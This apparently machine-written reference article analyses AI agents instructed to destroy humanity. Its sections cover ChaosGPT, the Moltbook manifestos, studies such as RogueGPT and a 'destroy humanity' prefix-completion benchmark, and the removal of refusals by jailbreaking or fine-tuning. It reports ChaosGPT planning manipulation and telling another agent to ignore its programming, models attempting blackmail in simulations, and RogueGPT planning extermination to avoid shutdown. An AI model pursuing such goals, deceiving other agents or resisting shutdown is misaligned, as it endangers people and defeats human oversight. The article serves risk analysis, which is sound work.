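# AI Agents Deliberately Given the Goal of Destroying Humanity

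## What it means to give an AI agent a hostile goal

A hostile agent is an artificial intelligence (AI) system to which a person has deliberately given the goal of killing or permanently ruining humanity. Most writing about catastrophe from AI concerns systems that their developers meant to be useful but that turn out to be dangerous, whereas a hostile agent that pursues its goal is doing what its maker intended. People have already made crude attempts to build one. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) describes a 2023 open-source project that turned the language model GPT-4 into an agent called ChaosGPT and instructed it to destroy humanity. Whether anyone could build a hostile agent capable enough to pose a serious threat is a separate question.

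### Models, agents and goals

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to produce text in reply to text. What it has learned is stored in its weights, the numbers that set how strongly each part of its network affects the next. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a long and expensive first stage of training, which exposes the model to billions or trillions of examples, and a cheaper second stage, which adjusts the result. Fine-tuning, which is part of the second stage, changes the weights through further training on a smaller set of examples, such as a collection of medical images. Developers also use this stage for refusal training, which teaches a model to decline harmful requests. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and alter it further. Some companies keep their weights private and sell access over the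 internet. Others publish them for anyone to download, and models released this way are called open-weight models.

On its own, a language model only produces text. To act as an agent, which pursues a goal over many steps, it needs a scaffold, which is ordinary software that runs the model in a loop. The scaffold typically sends the model the goal, notes from earlier steps and a list of tools, such as a web browser or a command line. The model returns a next step, such as a search query or a few lines of code. The scaffold carries out that step, adds the result to the notes and calls the model again. The goal is usually a sentence or two of plain language, often placed in the system prompt, which is a set of instructions that an operator puts before a task to set the model's role without changing the model.

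Experts disagree about whether such a system really has a goal. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 experts, one expert comment attributes harm to human values imprinted on a model rather than to any goals of its own. Another counts harmful action outside human intention as pursuit of a goal, even if the goal did not form as a person's would. The looser sense is enough for discussing hostile agents. In this sense, a goal is an outcome towards which the system steers its actions, trying something else when one attempt fails. The system does not need to feel hatred or be conscious, as Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, because its effects depend on its abilities, permissions and users, and on the safeguards around it.

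A terminal goal is an end in itself, while an instrumental goal is a means to something else. Money is an instrumental goal for most people who seek it. An AI system with almost any terminal goal could likewise come to seek resources, continued operation and freedom of action as instrumental goals, although Sienicki and Sienicki add that this depends on the system and its constraints. A hostile agent in the full sense has destroying humanity as its terminal goal and seeks money, computers or secrecy only as means to it.

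### One blackout under four descriptions

Suppose an AI system takes part in a cyberattack that cuts off a region's electricity for weeks, and people die. This could happen in four quite different ways.

The AI may be a tool. For example, a criminal gang that wants to attack a grid operator might ask a language model to help write the code. The gang chooses the target, judges the results and decides when to stop, so the attack ends if the police arrest its members.

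The deaths may instead be a side effect. For example, a company might tell an agent to obtain as much computing power as it can at the lowest price, and the agent might break into the grid's control system to divert electricity to a data centre. The grid fails and people die, but their deaths do not help the agent achieve its goal. The grid would have stayed up if the agent had found cheap electricity elsewhere.

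An agent may also be hostile without anyone intending it. For example, a developer might train it for routine network maintenance, but something nobody noticed in the training data gives it a general tendency to harm people. It then attacks the grid because doing so will hurt people.

Finally, a person may instruct an agent to exterminate humanity and then leave it to run unattended. The agent decides to cause a long blackout as one of several steps, though the person may never have thought about the power grid. Arresting that person does not stop the agent if it is running on computers the police have not found. Restoring the power does not stop it either, because the blackout was only a means to its goal.

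Real cases are harder to classify. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes simulations in which leading AI systems attempted blackmail and, in an extreme one, took actions that would foreseeably have caused a person's death, although nobody had trained or asked them to. This behavior is closer to the side-effect case than to unintended hostility, because the simulations put the systems' goals in conflict and the harm served some other goal.

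*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), from Google DeepMind, similarly groups risks partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. Misuse means that a user instructs an AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, and misalignment means that the system itself knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. A mistake is harm that the system did not foresee, and structural risks arise from the interaction of many parties with no single one at fault. The criminal gang and the would-be exterminator both count as misusers, so the scheme does not separate a tool from a hostile agent. If the person who wants humanity dead is the one who trained the model, the harm goes against no developer's intent, so it is neither misuse nor misalignment as defined. The paper does say that its areas are not exhaustive, but this gap matters in practice.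 Part of the paper's defence against misalignment treats the AI as an untrusted insider whose operator watches it and limits its access, and the maker of a hostile agent has no reason to do either.

Obedience does not protect against an AI system being given a hostile goal. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that AI aligned with human goals would itself create a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase that risk. They also hold that some approaches to alignment would, in principle, not make misuse easier.

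### Three ways of installing the goal

The simplest way to give an agent a hostile goal is to write it into the system prompt or the task and start the scaffold. This leaves the model's weights unchanged. The goal exists only as text that the scaffold supplies at every turn, so deleting the text removes the goal. Such an agent pursues humanity's destruction only because it was instructed to, so it is doubtful whether the goal is terminal. Refusal training is also an obstacle to this method. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) extrapolates from chatbots that this training will make agents resist plans that conflict with it. However, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that agents are often more likely to comply with harmful requests than the same models are as chatbots.

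People can try to remove a model's refusals. Jailbreaking uses prompts designed to get around the safeguards and leaves the weights unchanged, while malicious fine-tuning changes the weights so that the model stops declining. Removing refusals does not give the model a goal. A model without refusals will help with a massacre as readily as with a wedding speech, but it still needs an instruction before it becomes a hostile agent. Fine-tuning also requires access to the weights, or a company that lets customers fine-tune its model. People who run models on their own machines need suitable hardware and some technical ability, as *AI Agents and the Law* points out.

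A maker can go further by training hostility into the model, choosing examples or rewards so that it behaves hostilely without being asked. If training succeeds, the goal is stored in the model's weights, so there is no line of text to delete and every copy has the same tendency. This comes closest to a terminal goal. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how small the change can be. In 2022, researchers altered an AI system that designed drugs so that it rewarded toxicity instead of penalising it. Within six hours, it had generated 40,000 candidate chemical warfare agents. The system only proposed molecules, so it was not a hostile agent, but a single change to its reward was enough to reverse its purpose.

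The wish to end humanity, however, is harder to score than toxicity. Developers cannot fully predict what a model will learn from its training, and Bengio and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that researchers trained to collect a coin. During training, the coin was always in the same place. When the researchers moved it, the agent ignored the coin and went to the old location. People usually take such examples to show that well-meaning developers may get a goal they did not want. A malicious developer has the same difficulty, because training aimed at extermination might produce a model that only rants about it.

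### How the idea developed

In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy treats deliberate malice as a separate cause of danger. He classifies AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after deployment, and by the cause: on purpose, by mistake, from the environment (for instance, a cosmic ray flipping a bit of memory) or independently, through the system's own self-modification. The on-purpose category already covers most of the methods just described. Before deployment, someone may train a system on unsafe data, or a programmer, tester or janitor may sabotage it. After deployment, someone may feed a safe system false information, order it to do harm or break in and modify it. Yampolskiy expected AI products to which the buyer would "just add goals", which fairly describes a present-day agent and its system prompt.

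Yampolskiy also made the stronger claim that AI made malevolent on purpose is the most dangerous type and the hardest to defend against, because a deliberate designer can build in every fault that might otherwise arise by accident. Critics of AI safety research could answer worries about accidents by saying that a better implementation would avoid them, but that answer doesn't work for a system that is dangerous by design. The argument is sound for systems of equal ability. However, a careless laboratory with the best models in the world may well be more dangerous than a malicious amateur with poor ones, and the taxonomy includes no estimate of how often each would occur. Its "on purpose" column is also very broad. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database of AI risks whose classification by cause started from Yampolskiy's scheme, gives the example of someone using a language model to write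 fake news for political gain, where the AI is plainly a tool that a person is using.

A year later, Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) devoted a whole paper, *Unethical Research*, to malevolent AI. They followed the practice in computer security of publishing attacks so that others can repair the weaknesses, but withheld details that would help an attacker. They listed eleven kinds of people and organisations that might want such a system, from armies and corporations to criminals and doomsday cults. Most of these want power or profit and would lose everything if humanity died, so the list is much better evidence that someone would make malicious AI than that someone would make a hostile agent. To argue that such a system is possible, they relied on the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that any level of intelligence can go together with any goal. The thesis is about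 what could exist, and does not show that a particular instruction or training method will produce it. They also recognised early that open release lets more people find and repair faults, but lets people without much skill turn a safe product into a malevolent one.

By 2023 AI agents existed, and Hendrycks and colleagues based their argument on the difference between tools and agents. A tool such as a hammer serves its user's goals, whereas an agent acts autonomously in pursuit of open-ended ones. People could therefore build agents with dangerous goals and release them, which Hendrycks and colleagues call "unleashing" AI agents. One person would be enough to do this. If a million people could each launch such an agent, and each independently had a one-in-a-million chance of doing so, the chance that at least one would is about 63 per cent. With ten million people it is above 99.9 per cent.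 These figures are only an illustration, and they assume that the people willing to launch such an agent are also able to. That may be false, because most people who want everyone dead may lack the necessary competence. "Unleashing" also includes the release of powerful agents that nobody told to do harm, by people who think AI should be free or should displace humanity.

The question of where a deliberately hostile agent belongs gets its clearest answer from Critch and Tsimerman (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. Omnicide is the killing of all or almost all humans. They sort AI-driven omnicide by whether an intent to kill lies behind it and, if so, who holds that intent:

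- nobody, in which case the omnicide is unintentional;
- a state;
- an institution, such as a company;
- individuals;
- an AI system itself.

Critch and Tsimerman put a scenario that fits several categories into the earliest one on their list. Their AI category excludes any human intention to commit omnicide, so an agent that one person built to exterminate humanity falls under individuals, however independently it acts afterwards. That seems right for assigning responsibility and for prevention before the launch. It is less helpful after the launch, when the agent may carry on even if its maker has died or changed their mind. The intentional categories also include cases without a hostile agent, because Critch and Tsimerman borrow the legal doctrine of transferred intent. They count an omnicide as intentional even if someone meant to kill only some people and the killing spread, as in a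 war that escalated until it killed everyone. They present their scenarios as possibilities to avoid and attach no probabilities to them.

### The argument in five premises

Put together, these works suggest an argument that none of them sets out in full. Its conclusion is that someone could bring about the end of humanity by giving an AI agent that goal. It has five premises:

1. **Some people would do it.** At least one person or group wants humanity dead, or wants AI in its place, and would act on that wish. Bengio and colleagues accept that someone could design or instruct an AI system to undermine human control, but they see significant uncertainty about how common such motives are.
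2. **They can obtain a compliant model.** They find one that does not refuse, remove the refusals from one that does, or train their own.
3. **The goal will govern what it does.** The agent keeps working towards humanity's destruction over a long period, without refusing halfway, drifting to other tasks or producing nothing but threats.
4. **The agent can be capable enough.** It can plan and carry out actions that would kill or permanently ruin humanity if nobody stopped it.
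5. **Defences can fail.** Nobody detects and stops the agent in time, and the survivors of whatever it does cannot recover. Sienicki and Sienicki stress how much this demands, since people live in widely scattered places and some could adapt even after an unprecedented disaster.

The conclusion needs all five. A willing cult with a compliant but incompetent agent does not threaten humanity, and neither does a brilliant agent that loses track of its goal after an hour. In terms of probability, the chance of the outcome is the chance of the first premise, times the chance of the second given the first, and so on down the list:

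P(outcome) = P(1) × P(2 | 1) × P(3 | 1, 2) × P(4 | 1, 2, 3) × P(5 | 1, 2, 3, 4)

The product would be about 59 per cent if each factor were 90 per cent, and about 3 per cent if each were 50 per cent. Nobody has measured the real values, and a single change can affect more than one of them. An agent that is more able to do harm will usually also be better at escaping detection, so progress in AI can raise the fourth and fifth factors together. Publishing a model's weights can help a malicious user by raising the second factor and, if the model is strong, the fourth.

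Each premise therefore needs its own evidence. Sienicki and Sienicki likewise require every step in a supposed route to extinction to have its own empirical or theoretical support. They add that blocking an essential step lowers the risk from that route alone. Even if nobody could build a working hostile agent, AI systems could still kill people as a side effect or become hostile without anyone intending it.

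## Agents instructed to destroy humanity, from ChaosGPT to Moltbook

Whoever made ChaosGPT took a free program called Auto-GPT, gave it the goal of destroying humanity in plain language and let it run, without training a model. The attempt failed, but it left a public record of what an agent did when given this goal. A second case followed in early 2026, when accounts belonging to AI agents posted manifestos against humanity on a forum called Moltbook. It was hard to tell whether the agents or their owners were responsible.

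### How Auto-GPT worked

Auto-GPT is a scaffold that Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released on 30 March 2023. It used OpenAI's language models, either GPT-4 or the older and weaker GPT-3.5. The user first gave the agent a name, a role and up to five goals. Auto-GPT then ran the usual agent loop. In each cycle, the model had to return its "thoughts" about what to do next, its "reasoning", a short plan, a "criticism" of that plan and a command, such as a web search. The program carried out the command and saved the result in its notes for later cycles.

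The thoughts and the criticism were text that the scaffold prompted the model to write. The same model wrote both the plan and the criticism, so a mistake could easily go unnoticed and end up in the notes, where the next plan would build on it.

Auto-GPT normally waited for the user to approve each action. In "continuous mode" it skipped that step and kept going until the model reported that it had finished or someone stopped the program. Every cycle needed at least one paid request to OpenAI. At GPT-4's lowest price at the time, a cycle that sent about 3,000 words and received about 375 would have cost 15 cents, or $150 for a thousand cycles.

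### ChaosGPT's run

In early April 2023 a user posted a video of Auto-GPT running in continuous mode under the name ChaosGPT. Its five goals were to wipe out humanity, rule the world, sow chaos, control people through manipulation, and live forever. Some of these goals conflict, since wiping out humanity would leave nobody to rule or manipulate. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that the user also gave the agent the character of a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI". The agent could browse the web, read and write files, communicate with other GPT agents and run code.

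In its first output, the model wrote that it needed to find the most destructive weapons available to humans so that it could plan how to use them. Its plan, reproduced by Futurism, was to search Google for "most destructive weapons", analyse the results and write an article about them, and then design strategies for including the weapons in its long-term planning. Under "criticism", it wrote that it would need help from other GPT agents. The search found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a Soviet nuclear bomb tested in 1961 and the most powerful weapon ever detonated.

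The agent had no way to get such a bomb, and its output turned to gaining influence. According to Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023), it proposed tweeting about the Tsar Bomba to attract followers interested in destructive weapons. The Decoder reports that the agent's reasoning was that it needed more power before it could have such a weapon, and that manipulating people was the best way to get that power, as long as it stayed within the law. This legal limit was not part of the agent's five goals, and may have come from the model's training or from wording in the scaffold.

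Later in the run, ChaosGPT started a second agent using GPT-3.5 to do more research on deadly weapons. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT then produced a plan to deceive it and told it to ignore its programming. This failed, and ChaosGPT went back to searching Google by itself.

When Vice published its article, ChaosGPT had affected the world only by posting two tweets from an account with 19 followers. In one, it called human beings "among the most destructive and selfish creatures in existence" and said it was committed to eliminating them. Twitter reportedly suspended the account on 20 April.

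Accounts disagree about which model ChaosGPT used. The Decoder states that it ran on GPT-3.5, while Hendrycks and colleagues describe it as a version of GPT-4. Futurism connects it with GPT-4 only by quoting Auto-GPT's description of itself as an attempt to make GPT-4 autonomous. Vice names only the model behind the second agent. Since Auto-GPT could use both models, the main agent may have run on GPT-4 and the second on GPT-3.5. If the main agent also ran on GPT-3.5, the run did not test the best model publicly available at the time.

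### Why ChaosGPT failed

The failure was partly due to the model's poor choices about what to do. Its plan resembled a marketing campaign, with some research, an article and a social media account. It announced its intentions in public, where anyone who took them seriously could have tried to stop it. Its attempt at deception amounted to telling another agent to ignore its programming. Better tools would not have corrected these choices.

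Auto-GPT's scaffold had weaknesses that also affected harmless jobs. The model could read only a limited amount of text at once, so it lost track of what it had done and sometimes repeated the same subtask endlessly. ChaosGPT's goal made this worse. Someone who asks an agent to compare headphones can check the finished comparison, but ChaosGPT could not tell from search results whether it was any closer to destroying humanity, so it could count another search or saved note as an achievement.

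ChaosGPT also had no weapons, laboratory or accomplices, and it depended on a paid service that OpenAI could have cut off. But it had an internet connection and could run code, both of which are useful to a competent attacker. Press accounts describe no attempt to earn money, break into a computer or copy the agent to another machine. ChaosGPT used so little of the access it had that limited access was probably not its main constraint in this run.

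Developers have since greatly improved both models and scaffolds, so ChaosGPT is a poor guide to what the same five goals would produce today. It is better evidence about the people involved, though it only slightly supports the premise that some people would deliberately launch a hostile agent, because someone who films the attempt and posts it online may well be joking or giving a warning. It gives more support to the premise that they could obtain a compliant model, since the main agent accepted the goal and planned towards it, although the GPT-3.5 agent refused to help.

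### The Moltbook manifestos

Moltbook, a Reddit-style forum for AI agents only, opened in late January 2026. Its agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger built for personal assistants that handle calendars, email and files. Within days the forum had debates about machine consciousness, manifestos that declared humanity obsolete, and a religion about crustaceans. An account named "Evil" called for human extinction.

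Observers had doubts from the beginning. *Moltbook, a social network where AI agents hang together* (Ma, 2026) warned on 31 January that people might have written some of the most sensational posts themselves or prompted bots to write them. The article quotes Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who studies AI, as saying that Moltbook was creating a shared fictional setting for many AIs, which would make it hard to separate what was real from "AI roleplaying personas".

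Operators of OpenClaw agents describe an agent's character in ordinary text files, including SOUL.md, which sets its tone, interests and boundaries. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) explains that SOUL.md, HEARTBEAT.md and MEMORY.md specify what an agent believes, how it behaves, when it posts and what it remembers between sessions. Anyone who wanted a misanthropic agent could describe one in SOUL.md, and the agent could then post in that character without further prompting.

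A manifesto on Moltbook could therefore have come about in several ways:

- a person wrote it and posted it through an agent's account;
- a person told an agent to write it;
- a person wrote a hostile character into SOUL.md, and the agent later produced the manifesto on its own schedule;
- an agent with an ordinary character produced it after reading other posts.

Only the last would show hostility that nobody had asked for. An agent whose SOUL.md file gives it the goal of eliminating humanity is like ChaosGPT with a better scaffold, even if its operator wrote none of the manifesto.

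### Li's attempt to find the authors

In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to distinguish human prompting from automatic posting using the timing of accounts' posts. The data cover 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from 55,932 agents over fourteen days. OpenClaw agents wake at regular intervals, called a heartbeat in the software, to check the forum and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to itself should post fairly regularly, and that human prompts at odd moments should disrupt this pattern.

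Li measured the regularity of an account's posting by the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by the average gap. An account that posts exactly every four hours scores 0. Li treated scores below 0.5 as autonomous, scores above 1.0 as human-influenced and everything between as ambiguous. Only the 9,838 accounts with at least five posts, 17.6 per cent of the total, could be scored. Li classed 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as ambiguous.

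Li then used keywords to find the first post on each of six themes that had attracted public attention, and scored its author. Li also looked at what happened after a security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. When the forum returned on 3 February, every agent needed new login credentials. If a theme became much rarer afterwards, Li took this as a sign that it had depended on people's efforts.

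| Theme | Timing of the first author's posts | Fall in the theme's share after the restart | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI consciousness | Irregular | 2.53-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Crustacean religion | Irregular | 2.88-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Cryptocurrency | Irregular | 2.48-fold | Probably human-seeded |
| Hostility to humans | Ambiguous | 7.22-fold | Probably human-seeded |
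| Talk of "my human" | Not classified | 3.93-fold | Suggested by the platform |
| Secret languages | Not classified | 1.55-fold | Mixed |

None of the six themes began with a clearly autonomous account, which is good reason to distrust headlines about machines spontaneously turning against people. Li also cites findings by the security company Wiz that about 17,000 human accounts controlled the 1.5 million agents Moltbook claimed, and by 404 Media that Moltbook's exposed database let people post as any agent. One group of 118 identical posts that included the words "No more humans" was spam asking for upvotes, and all of the posts came from accounts with very irregular timing.

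The evidence about the manifestos is weaker than the table suggests. The first post that matched the anti-human keywords appeared on 30 January, from an account that scored 0.881, in the ambiguous range. Li attributes the theme to people only because its share of posts fell so sharply after the restart, from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent. Talk of "my human" also fell almost fourfold, but Li attributes that fall to a disruption to the platform's own suggested topics. A fall after the restart can therefore have causes other than the loss of human prompting. Interest in the theme might have faded anyway, and many early agents never came back. The keywords are also crude, since they include the phrase "humans are", which appears in many friendly sentences.

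The study does not identify the account "Evil" or its manifesto. The first matching post is anonymous, and nothing in the study connects it with "Evil". The study therefore does not show whether a person wrote the call for extinction, ordered it or put the idea into a character file.

Timing is an indirect sign of human involvement, and the timing of a fully automatic agent's posts could look ambiguous. Suppose an agent wakes every four hours without human involvement and has the same chance, *p*, of posting each time. Over many posts, the expected coefficient of variation of the gaps between them is √(1 − *p*). An agent that posts half the times it wakes would score about 0.71. One that posts 22 per cent of the times it wakes would score about 0.88, the same as the author of that first anti-human post. An agent would have to post more than three-quarters of the times it wakes to score below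 0.5.

The shutdown could cause a larger error. Li calls it a 44-hour outage, but by the times given in the study it lasted about 68 hours. An agent that posted 22 times, every four hours except for one 68-hour gap, would score about 1.9, well inside the human-influenced range. Li's listed steps for calculating the score do not include removing this gap. If it was left in, the study may have counted some perfectly regular agents as evidence of human prompting.

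Li uses the shutdown as the main check on the method, but the results conflict. Li reports that accounts with irregular timing returned first, making up 87.7 per cent of those that posted in the first six hours. But Li also attributes a burst of regular posting between 3 and 6 February to automatic agents resuming before their operators did, because they needed no manual reconfiguration. That explanation is hard to square with Li's own report that every agent's credentials had stopped working.

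Li also checked the content of the posts for signs of human direction, such as advertising, reports of finished tasks and forced talk about being an AI, and found no significant association between these signs and the timing scores (P = 0.20). Li interprets this to mean that the two measure separate aspects of human influence, since a person can set an agent to advertise on a regular schedule. One or both may also be poor measures of human influence. Deciding between these explanations would require a set of posts whose true origin was known, which Li acknowledges not having.

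Even a perfect version of this method would miss the most important case here, an agent that a person deliberately gave a hostile SOUL.md, because agents with hostile and friendly files run on the same kind of schedule. Regular timing could show that nobody prompted a particular manifesto, but someone would have to read the file to learn whether a person had asked for the character behind it.

### Whether the goal belongs to the agent

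An agent that acts on a hostile goal written into its instructions may be playing a role rather than pursuing a goal of its own. The model learned from human writing, which includes many stories about machines that turn on their makers. When told to be a "destructive, power-hungry, manipulative AI", it produces what such a character would probably say. On this view, ChaosGPT tweeted about eliminating humanity because villains in stories say such things. 10a Labs similarly calls Moltbook's agents "directed personas", whose human creators decide what they believe.

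The opposing view is that only conduct matters. When a scaffold carries out whatever the model writes, a command to delete a file deletes the file, whether or not the model was playing a role. This is correct about the harm, but the role-play view still matters because a model playing a role should behave differently from one with a settled goal. A model playing a villain may prefer dramatic steps to effective ones. It may also drop the role when the text it is given starts to look like a different kind of story.

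*RogueGPT* (Buscemi and Proverbio, 2024) used OpenAI's customisation feature to give a version of ChatGPT-4 a short document on an invented ethics of pure selfishness, without using code or changing the model's weights. The customised model endorsed exterminating an imaginary people, but condemned Hitler when asked a similar question about him. The selfish ethics did not govern its answers on subjects that its training had covered thoroughly.

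RogueGPT also wrote a plan for exterminating humanity. The researchers, Buscemi and Proverbio, had told it in their question that people would shut it down within two months and that extermination was the only way for it to survive. When they gave the same ethics to ChatGPT-4 through its normal interface, it refused to adopt them. The experiment showed that a safeguard had a gap in 2024, but not that the model wanted anything, and it is now mostly of historical interest.

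Observers can test how strongly an agent holds an instructed goal without settling what the model is really like inside. They can check whether the goal persists when the agent changes tasks, whether the agent acts on the goal or only talks about it, and whether it resists correction. They would also need to run each test on the same agent with a harmless goal, because an agent that persists with a destructive goal might persist with any goal.

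Persistence is hard to judge from the cases so far. Futurism puts the ChaosGPT video at roughly 25 minutes, which is too short to show much. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar et al., 2026) examined 1.3 million Moltbook posts and found that 91.4 per cent of authors never returned to their own threads. Someone who wanted to recruit allies against humanity would presumably read the replies, but almost all the agents behaved this way, whatever they had posted about, and until about 1 March the checklist Moltbook sent them did not tell them to look for replies. The paper also found that the agents largely ignored general advice but changed their behaviour quickly when an instruction became a numbered step or a fixed limit. It reports that they had no lasting memory between sessions, whereas 10a Labs describes a file meant to provide it.

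These findings suggest that a role may not wear off if the scaffold repeats the goal to the agent at every step. An operator who put extermination on the checklist, with concrete tasks under it, might get much steadier behaviour than one who only described a hateful personality. Ordinary software would maintain the goal, so role-play could be enough to make the goal largely govern what the agent does. This would still be liable to fail where the scaffold's reminder did not reach, for instance when the agent handed part of the work to another agent, as ChaosGPT did.

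ChaosGPT went no further than searching the web and tweeting, and the Moltbook manifestos were only posts. Other posts on Moltbook could have hurt someone. 10a Labs classified 3,378 of 228,684 posts, or about 1.5 per cent, as explicitly malicious, including attempts to steal passwords and to get other agents to run harmful commands. Theft and fraud are enough to explain those posts, without any wish to end humanity. 10a Labs put anti-human rhetoric in a separate category for manipulative language, along with flattery and appeals to fear.

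No one reported testing whether ChaosGPT would resist correction, for example by telling it midway that its goal had changed and watching whether it obeyed, objected or secretly carried on. The clearest resistance in its run came from the GPT-3.5 agent, which said it was for peace and maintained that position when ChaosGPT told it to ignore its programming. That refusal probably came from training, whereas ChaosGPT's hostility came from a few lines of text that the user could have deleted at any time. Hostility trained into a model's weights might be as hard to override with instructions as that refusal was.

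By these standards, neither ChaosGPT nor any agent on Moltbook has shown that destroying humanity was its terminal goal. Both cases fit the role-play view better. This is somewhat reassuring about the agents people have launched, but it leaves open what a more capable model would do if it were given the same role and a scaffold that kept it in that role.

### A benchmark with a "destroy humanity" prompt

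Cui, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Threaten Human Survival?*, measured hostile output more systematically than a video or a forum allows, using 2,138 test items, half in English and half in Chinese. Each item is the opening of a first-person statement by an AI in conflict with humans, with themes such as revenge, betrayal and escape from control. They wrote 70 items themselves and used the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3.2 to generate the rest, which they then filtered by hand.

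The test uses prefix completion, in which the user writes the beginning of a model's reply and the model continues it. Cui and colleagues chose this method partly because earlier research had found that models portray characters less faithfully the more immoral they are. Refusal training often works by making a model open its reply with a refusal, but in prefix completion the user has already written the opening. The researchers ran ten models under two system prompts. One told the model that it was loyal to humans. The other told it that it was a malevolent AI with unlimited power, that humans were its enemies and that its goal was to destroy humanity.

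Another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored the results using examples that people had marked. The resistance score measures how hostile the text is towards humans. The threat score measures whether it contains specific and feasible actions that an AI could take against them, now or in the future. The table below gives both scores, on a scale of 0 to 100, for six of the models under the loyal prompt. For comparison, Cui and colleagues adapted items from AdvBench, an older collection of harmful requests.

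| Model | Resistance, English items | Threat, English items | Resistance, AdvBench | Threat, AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 66.4 | 39.8 | 7.9 | 5.9 |
| Kimi-K2 | 65.8 | 36.0 | 7.5 | 6.0 |
| Qwen3-30B | 60.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 4.0 |
| Doubao-1.5-Pro | 54.9 | 36.0 | 1.1 | 0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 24.4 | 7.6 | 2.1 | 1.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 21.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Cui and colleagues report that all ten models had very high resistance scores under the "destroy humanity" prompt, and that models that reason better had higher threat scores. Asking a model to continue a second time raised both scores further. The results under the loyal prompt are more surprising, because the system prompt conflicted with the opening and the models often followed the opening. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a resistance score of 63.2 when it reasoned step by step before answering, which was hardly any better than when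 it didn't.

The comparison with AdvBench exaggerates the difference because both scores measure an AI's hostility or danger to humans. A model could fully comply with a request to explain how to commit an ordinary crime and still score close to zero. DeepSeek models also wrote most of the test items and judged the answers, and a DeepSeek model ranked first. That may be a coincidence, but a mix of writers and judges would have made the result more convincing.

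The main limitation is that the models were asked to continue an angry machine's prewritten opening lines, and the natural continuation is more anger. Cui and colleagues go further and say that models tend to retaliate when humans act against them. They base this on measurements of attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier words when it produces the next one. In the model they examined, threatening words drew on earlier words about humans restricting the AI. Any competent continuation of a revenge story would likely show the same pattern, so it is not evidence of a motive.

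A further experiment offered the models equal numbers of tools for protecting humans and for destroying them. After the hostile openings, the models strongly tended to choose the destructive ones. This is worrying for anyone who connects a model to real equipment and lets strangers write part of its output. However, Cui and colleagues assume that a model can call dangerous tools, and they concede that present models cannot directly operate such tools in the real world. The models also did not have to find a tool, gain access to it, recover when it failed, or return to the goal after doing something else.

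## Removing a model's refusals by fine-tuning

A language model may refuse to work towards human extinction, as ChaosGPT's second agent did. How hard it is to get past that refusal depends mainly on who controls the model's weights.

### Why refusals hold better on a hosted model

During refusal training, a developer shows a model many harmful requests and adjusts its weights until declining becomes the most likely reply. This changes how the model responds much more than what it knows, so a model that declines to discuss a dangerous virus has usually kept whatever it learned about viruses. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes a 2023 finding that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over the model's existing abilities, and that a little further training can revive them.

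Refusals can fail even when nobody changes the model's weights. According to the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), sophisticated attackers got past safeguards about half the time when they had ten attempts. Companies that host models therefore add other safeguards. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists filters on the model's inputs and outputs, identity checks on customers, monitoring for misuse and enforcement of the rules of use. A host can also withdraw a faulty model. In April 2025 OpenAI reversed an update to its hosted model GPT-4o after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, which it released for download that August and which people were later downloading more than three million times a month.

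Monitoring by the model's host is especially important against a hostile agent because many of the steps towards a massacre, such as renting a server or writing to a supplier, look innocent on their own. A scaffold sends the model hundreds of separate requests, and the model can respond only to the text in each one. The host can review everything an account has sent over several weeks and close the account, which stops the agent unless its maker has another model ready.

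None of this applies to someone who runs downloaded weights privately. The filters are separate software that the user can leave out. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, warned in July 2026 that a developer who releases weights permanently loses the options a host has, because copies can spread and run on private systems where no one can monitor them.

### How hosted models respond to extreme requests

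The Attempt-to-Persuade Eval, from the research organisation FAR.AI, tests whether models will try to talk people into terrible things. It tells a model to persuade a user of some statement and checks whether the model tries. In August 2025, many leading models would try to persuade someone to commit a crime that the models would have refused to help with directly.

*Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, February 2026), a follow-up study, tested whether three newer models would attempt persuasion on topics that included mass murder, torture and human trafficking. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 hardly ever did. Google's Gemini 3 Pro did so without any jailbreak, in about 90 per cent of cases with low reasoning and about 25 per cent with high reasoning. The rate for its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 35 per cent. Rates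 rose and fell across successive Gemini versions with no clear trend, which suggests that Google had not been testing for this behaviour consistently.

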